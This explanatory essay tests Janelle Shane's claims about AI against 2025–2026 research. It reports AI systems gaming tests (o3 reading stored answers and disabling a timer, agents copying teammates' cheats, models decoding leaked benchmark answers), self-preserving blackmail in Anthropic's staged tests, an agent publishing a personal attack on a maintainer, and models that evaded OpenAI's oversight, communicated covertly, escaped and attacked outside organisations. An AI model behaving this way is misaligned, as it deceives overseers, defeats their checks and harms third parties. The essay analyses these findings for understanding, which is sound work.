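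A month after the tweet, Tesla was less definite. Associated Press' *Tesla looking at cameras, radar in Florida crash* (2016) cites a person familiar with a Senate briefing, who said Tesla's engineers had two theories. Either the camera and radar both missed the truck, or the camera missed it and the computer dismissed the radar signal as false, perhaps as coming from a sign or an overpass. The NTSB found no record that the car had detected the truck at all, so the sign theory remains unconfirmed.

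Shane combines two explanations that concern different parts of the car. The camera system was trained mainly on the backs of vehicles, but the supposed confusion with a sign happened when the car processed the radar signal. Tesla deliberately filtered out overhead signs because braking hard for every one would also be dangerous. Musk told Fortune (2016) that an update relying more on radar, and on data from other Teslas, would "very likely" have saved Brown.

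### Did these systems do exactly what people asked?

One way to tell a wrong objective from a wrong lesson is to test the system in new conditions, using the same score. The falling tower fully satisfies its objective, so more trials will not help until somebody changes that objective. A fish classifier that relies on fingers meets its objective in training but scores worse on pictures without anglers. Its objective can stay the same, because adding pictures of tench without people to the training data would make fingers a poor guide.

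Shane's phrase applies to the fish only if "what we ask" means the examples people supply rather than the task they had in mind. She does use it that way, but then it explains very little, because almost any mistake a system learns from its data counts as doing what we ask.

Better data doesn't fully solve this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 vision-language models on 124 misleading patterns and found that even the best models often relied on these patterns. Extra training on artificial examples helped models handle patterns they had not seen before but lowered their overall performance.

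The résumé sorter could belong on either side. If its models penalized "women's" because the word was rare, a more balanced set of résumés would help. If they had learned to predict the choices of recruiters who favoured men, more résumés from the same company would only help them predict those choices more accurately. Amazon would then have needed to train them to predict something else, such as how well people did the job after being hired, though that measure can also be biased.

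The crash fits the phrase least well. The system's makers had not asked it to drive under a trailer or to brake for crossing traffic. Training it on side views of trucks might have helped later cars, but it could not protect people already relying on an ability their cars lacked. The NTSB therefore recommended that carmakers prevent such systems from operating outside the conditions they were built for. In September 2016 Tesla had begun shutting off automatic steering for drivers who needed three warnings, but Autopilot could still operate on any road with adequate lane markings.

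## Do the talk's claims hold for the AI of 2025 and 2026?

Shane described the AI of 2019, and most of her examples were simulated robots or small networks with one job each. Many current systems are agents built on large language models, and they can run programs, edit files and send emails. A large language model is a neural network that first learns to predict text, as the ice cream network did, but on a far larger scale. Developers then train it further by reinforcement learning. Three of the talk's claims need separate tests on these systems: that AI does what people ask rather than what they mean, that it does so because it is too simple to understand them, and that it will not rebel.

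### Cheating on programming tasks

Language models do game their tests. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes its tests of OpenAI's model o3 on software and AI research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scoring software compared the program's result with a correct answer it had already calculated. o3's program found that answer inside the running software and returned it. It also disabled a step the timer relied on, so it seemed to finish almost instantly.

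METR caught an early version of o3 cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks, and in every run of one task from another set. In the second set, the model could see all of the scoring code, which may have prompted it to look for loopholes and made them easier to find.

Nobody had told Sims's creatures not to fall over, but METR tried telling o3 not to cheat on a task that asked it to speed up another program. METR ran each wording 20 times. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reprints the results.

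| Added to the task | Runs in which o3 planned to cheat |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 95% |
| Please do not cheat | 80% |
| Please do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the result will help Alzheimer's research | 70% |

None of the wordings in the table worked well. The gap between 70% and 95% is only five runs, which is too small to show which one works best.

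In a much larger study, *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether agents pick up cheating from each other. Vaid fixed the design and predictions before each experiment. The agents received programming problems in which one test accepted only a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade tailoring code to the tests and required agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task properly.

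Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. Other agents could open a file of their teammates' code, with each piece labeled "accepted" or "rejected". Of those that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. These figures come from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, which made up four fifths of all the agents. In another model, gpt-5.6-terra, a single accepted cheat raised the rate from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5, from Anthropic, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

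Catching cheats did not fully stop cheating from spreading. When an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one still cheated. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. It reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the rates may not apply to other work.

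### Two meanings of "what we ask"

The AI that built the falling tower was given only a score to maximize. A language model is shaped by reward in training and then given instructions in words. o3 cheated on METR's tests even though METR gave it no reward for its scores. METR's explanation is that cheating had earned reward in training and the behavior carried over.

A small calculation shows how training can teach this even if every instruction forbids it. Suppose a model could fool the grader, the program that scores its work, on a fraction q of its training tasks. Suppose also that an honest attempt would succeed on a fraction s of those same tasks. A model that cheats whenever it can, and otherwise works honestly, then has an average lead over an honest model of

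q(1 − s).

If q is 0.05 and s is 0.4, the lead is 0.03. That is small, but training pushes towards whatever scores higher, and the instruction affects the score only if the grader checks whether it was followed.

Shane's explanation, that AI doesn't understand what people want, fits this behaviour poorly. After o3 had planned the graphics chip cheat, METR asked whether the plan followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. This means o3 could recognize the conflict when asked, though it may not have considered it while planning. On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, so misunderstanding still explains part of the problem.

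In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found a way to distinguish a model that obeys its developer from one that tries to please its grader. The two normally act alike because the grader rewards what the developer wants. The researchers took snapshots of o3 from different stages of its training, made two copies of each, and trained both copies on thousands of invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

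Each copy then had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and faced a coding task that it could complete only with that tool. Reversing both preferences matters because if the researchers had changed only the grader's, a model might have inferred that its developer wanted the same thing.

| Snapshot of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
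|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot had learned what its developer wanted but did something else, and it often wrote in its reasoning that it was choosing the grader's preference. OpenAI had given these snapshots no safety training, so 87% is not an estimate for the o3 that the public used. The trend may also vary by task. On harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, the grader's influence grew clearly in two of the four main tests, but the evidence from the other two was mixed.

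One of Vaid's results fits the same explanation. The team instructions included a sentence stating that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. When lone agents received that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, although their instructions still forbade cheating. Without the sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated.

Shane's claim that AI does "exactly what we ask" therefore holds only if "what we ask" means the reward, not the prompt. An AI that cheats after a user types "please do not cheat" is disregarding the instruction, not taking it too literally.

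Her earthworm comparison holds up less well. In March 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which published test it was taking, found the encoded answers online and decoded them. Rogero counts two successes and sixteen failures. Even two successes show abilities beyond a worm's. The example also shows why a more capable model may not behave better.

### Blackmail and break-ins

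In 2025 Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies for something close to the rebellion in films. Each model handled email for a fictional firm and learned from the messages that an executive was having an affair and was about to replace it. Most models blackmailed him at least some of the time, and the worst did so in 96% of runs. None misbehaved in a control version that had no threat of replacement and no conflict between the model's goal and the firm's plans.

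Anthropic had written the story so that blackmail looked like the only option, and it knew of no such case in real use. Fortune (2025) quoted Anthropic's researchers as admitting that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm".

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that such stories reveal little about how a model would behave elsewhere. They compare the model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone. They also suggest putting the same kind of conflict in a harmless story, such as one in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model wavers between the desserts as it does between finishing a task and shutting down, its behavior in the shutdown story seems alarming only because of the plot.

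Anthropic's control version partly addresses this, because it shows that the threat and the conflicting goals made a difference. It can't show whether the model was protecting itself or following the cues of a familiar kind of story. The actor comparison is only partly reassuring for safety, because an agent that plays a blackmailer while connected to a real email account sends a real threat.

Anthropic's later work gives the role-playing explanation some support. *Teaching Claude why* traces the blackmail mainly to the model's original training on text, which later training had failed to correct, and not to badly chosen rewards. The company blamed "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving", according to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*. If that is right, the rebellious AI of films is relevant after all, as training data, and the blackmail resembles the talk's example of the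 AI that looked for fingers to identify a fish, because both behaviors were learned from the training data. Shane had made a similar point to SmartBrief about a chatbot that flirted with a reporter, saying that the models' sources include science fiction full of lovestruck and murderous robots.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test. Training on examples much like the test cut the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%, but the rate fell to 3% when the example answers also reasoned about values. Anthropic got the same improvement from a far smaller set of examples in which the model advised people facing their own ethical dilemmas. The company still says its checks cannot rule out a Claude model choosing catastrophic action.

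Other failures have replaced the blackmail. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes simulated situations in which recent models from several companies overrode their instructions, usually openly but sometimes in secret. The researchers were searching for failures, so their rates do not indicate how common these are in ordinary use. The paper also mentions a real case in which a volunteer rejected an agent's code for matplotlib, a programming library, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind.

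The most serious real incident in Rogero's review happened at OpenAI. For more than two months in 2026, the company's models exploited an internal system for managing software. At first they used it to pass messages to each other, and later they had administrator control of it. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in early July. It removed the models' access, fixed the weaknesses and continued training. Within days the models had found another way to communicate. They then broke out onto the internet and attacked several organizations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and tests.

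No researcher had scripted this, and the models had escaped the company's control, so the talk's assurance that AI is "not nearly smart enough" to rebel no longer holds as a statement about ability. However, the models were apparently trying to cheat on tests they had been set, so the incident resembles the talk's example of the falling tower, except that it harmed outsiders. It is not evidence that the models were hostile to people or had a lasting goal of their own. Earlier in 2026, before the attack, METR had examined agents that AI companies used internally. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that these agents plausibly had the ability and motive to begin running on a small scale without human knowledge.

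### The easiest route

Shane gave a different reason for calm at the end of her April 2018 post on AI Weirdness. She wrote that machine learning takes the easiest route to a solution, and that because "kill all humans" is "really really hard", it will bake a delicious cake instead if that also solves the problem.

This joke contains a sensible argument. Searches tend to reach simple tricks first, and a plan to harm humanity would have many steps, with people resisting along the way. METR also found in 2025 that o3's cheating was mostly harmless and easy to spot, which supports Shane's view.

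But how hard a plan is depends on who attempts it, and a modest gain in reliability at each step can make an unlikely plan likely to succeed. If a plan has 20 steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole plan succeeds with probability p²⁰, assuming the steps are independent and can't be retried. That is 12% for p = 0.9 and 82% for p = 0.99.

Closing a loophole can leave a more harmful one as the easiest route. Rogero describes agents that escalated when someone closed an easy way to cheat. Those that could not find leaked answers looked for the test's source code, and when developers blocked that, the agents tried workarounds or copies on other sites. The attack on Hugging Face was an extreme case of the same pattern.

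Several writers have argued that the gap Shane describes, between what people ask for and what they want, becomes more dangerous as machines improve. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a machine may act too fast for people to step in, so they should make sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they really want.

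In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that even a harmless goal could lead to conflict, because staying switched on and gathering resources would help with almost any goal. A capable machine might therefore do both, and might behave well until it was strong enough not to need to. In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot that fetches coffee. The robot has a reason to stop people switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

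Shane's argument compares two ways of finishing a job. Bostrom and Russell are concerned with steps that would make almost any job more certain to succeed, so having an easy way to make a cake does not address their concern. An agent that maximizes its chance of making a cake still benefits from a second oven and from keeping people away from its off switch.

The arguments are weakest in assuming an agent that plans consistently towards a fixed goal. Summerfield and colleagues note that a formal version of the argument averages over all theoretically possible reward functions. Developers use particular ones, and many of the tasks they set are short. A language model that takes on whatever role its prompt suggests also looks unlike Bostrom's single-minded machine, although an agent trained for months to raise a score may resemble it more.

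The evidence on whether more capable models cheat more is mixed. Rogero finds that they cheat in more sophisticated ways, but not always more often. Two of the comparisons he reviews found more cheating in more capable models, though OpenAI's GPT models were an exception in one and Claude was an exception in the other. A third comparison found less. The formula q(1 − s) may explain the mixed results, since a more capable model can find more loopholes, which raises q, but can also do more of the tasks honestly, which raises s. Wiener's worry depends only on cheating becoming more sophisticated, because one cheat that nobody can stop in time may be enough.

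Shane and Russell also disagree about the remedy. She wants people to learn how to phrase their requests, while he wants machines to stay uncertain about what people want, so that they have a reason to accept correction. METR's experiment with different wordings is evidence against relying on phrasing alone.

### Shane's later views

Shane has mostly kept to her view that AI lacks understanding. In Scientific American's *Please Don’t Ask AI If Something Is Poisonous*, from about March 2025, she said that AI still made the same kinds of mistakes as at the very beginning. Her example was a giraffe born without spots in 2023, which image-labelling programs kept describing as spotted.

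Shane saw that people now ask for correct information, while the models learn in training "to sound correct". She concluded that nobody should use generative AI where a correct answer matters. Her argument applies the talk's point about proxies to chatbots, and it is a good description of a model that only predicts text. But it leaves out the training that produced o3, in which programs check answers and reward those that pass. That training favors correct answers whenever being correct is the easiest way to pass.

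She told the magazine that she had not predicted how willing people would be to use or sell bad text. Her example was AI-written guides to mushroom hunting, some of which contain dangerous advice. The seller gets exactly what he asked for and the buyer bears the risk, much as with a social media feed. She was more positive about uses that can tolerate errors, such as voicemail transcription, and about drug discovery, where laboratories test the program's suggestions.

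In a 2024 post on her blog AI Weirdness, Shane describes trying to get ChatGPT to revise a picture of a box with a tyrannosaurus hidden inside. She asked it to turn the dinosaur on the label towards the word "DANGER", but over several attempts the dinosaur faced the wrong way, covered the word and finally melted. ChatGPT failed because it could not do what she asked, not because it found a loophole, and the talk's central claim leaves out this kind of failure.

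In these interviews and posts, Shane does not discuss agents that recognize a cheat and use it anyway. Her post of 6 November 2026, *Laser Light Cannon*, reviews the optics of a weapon from the cartoon Steven Universe.
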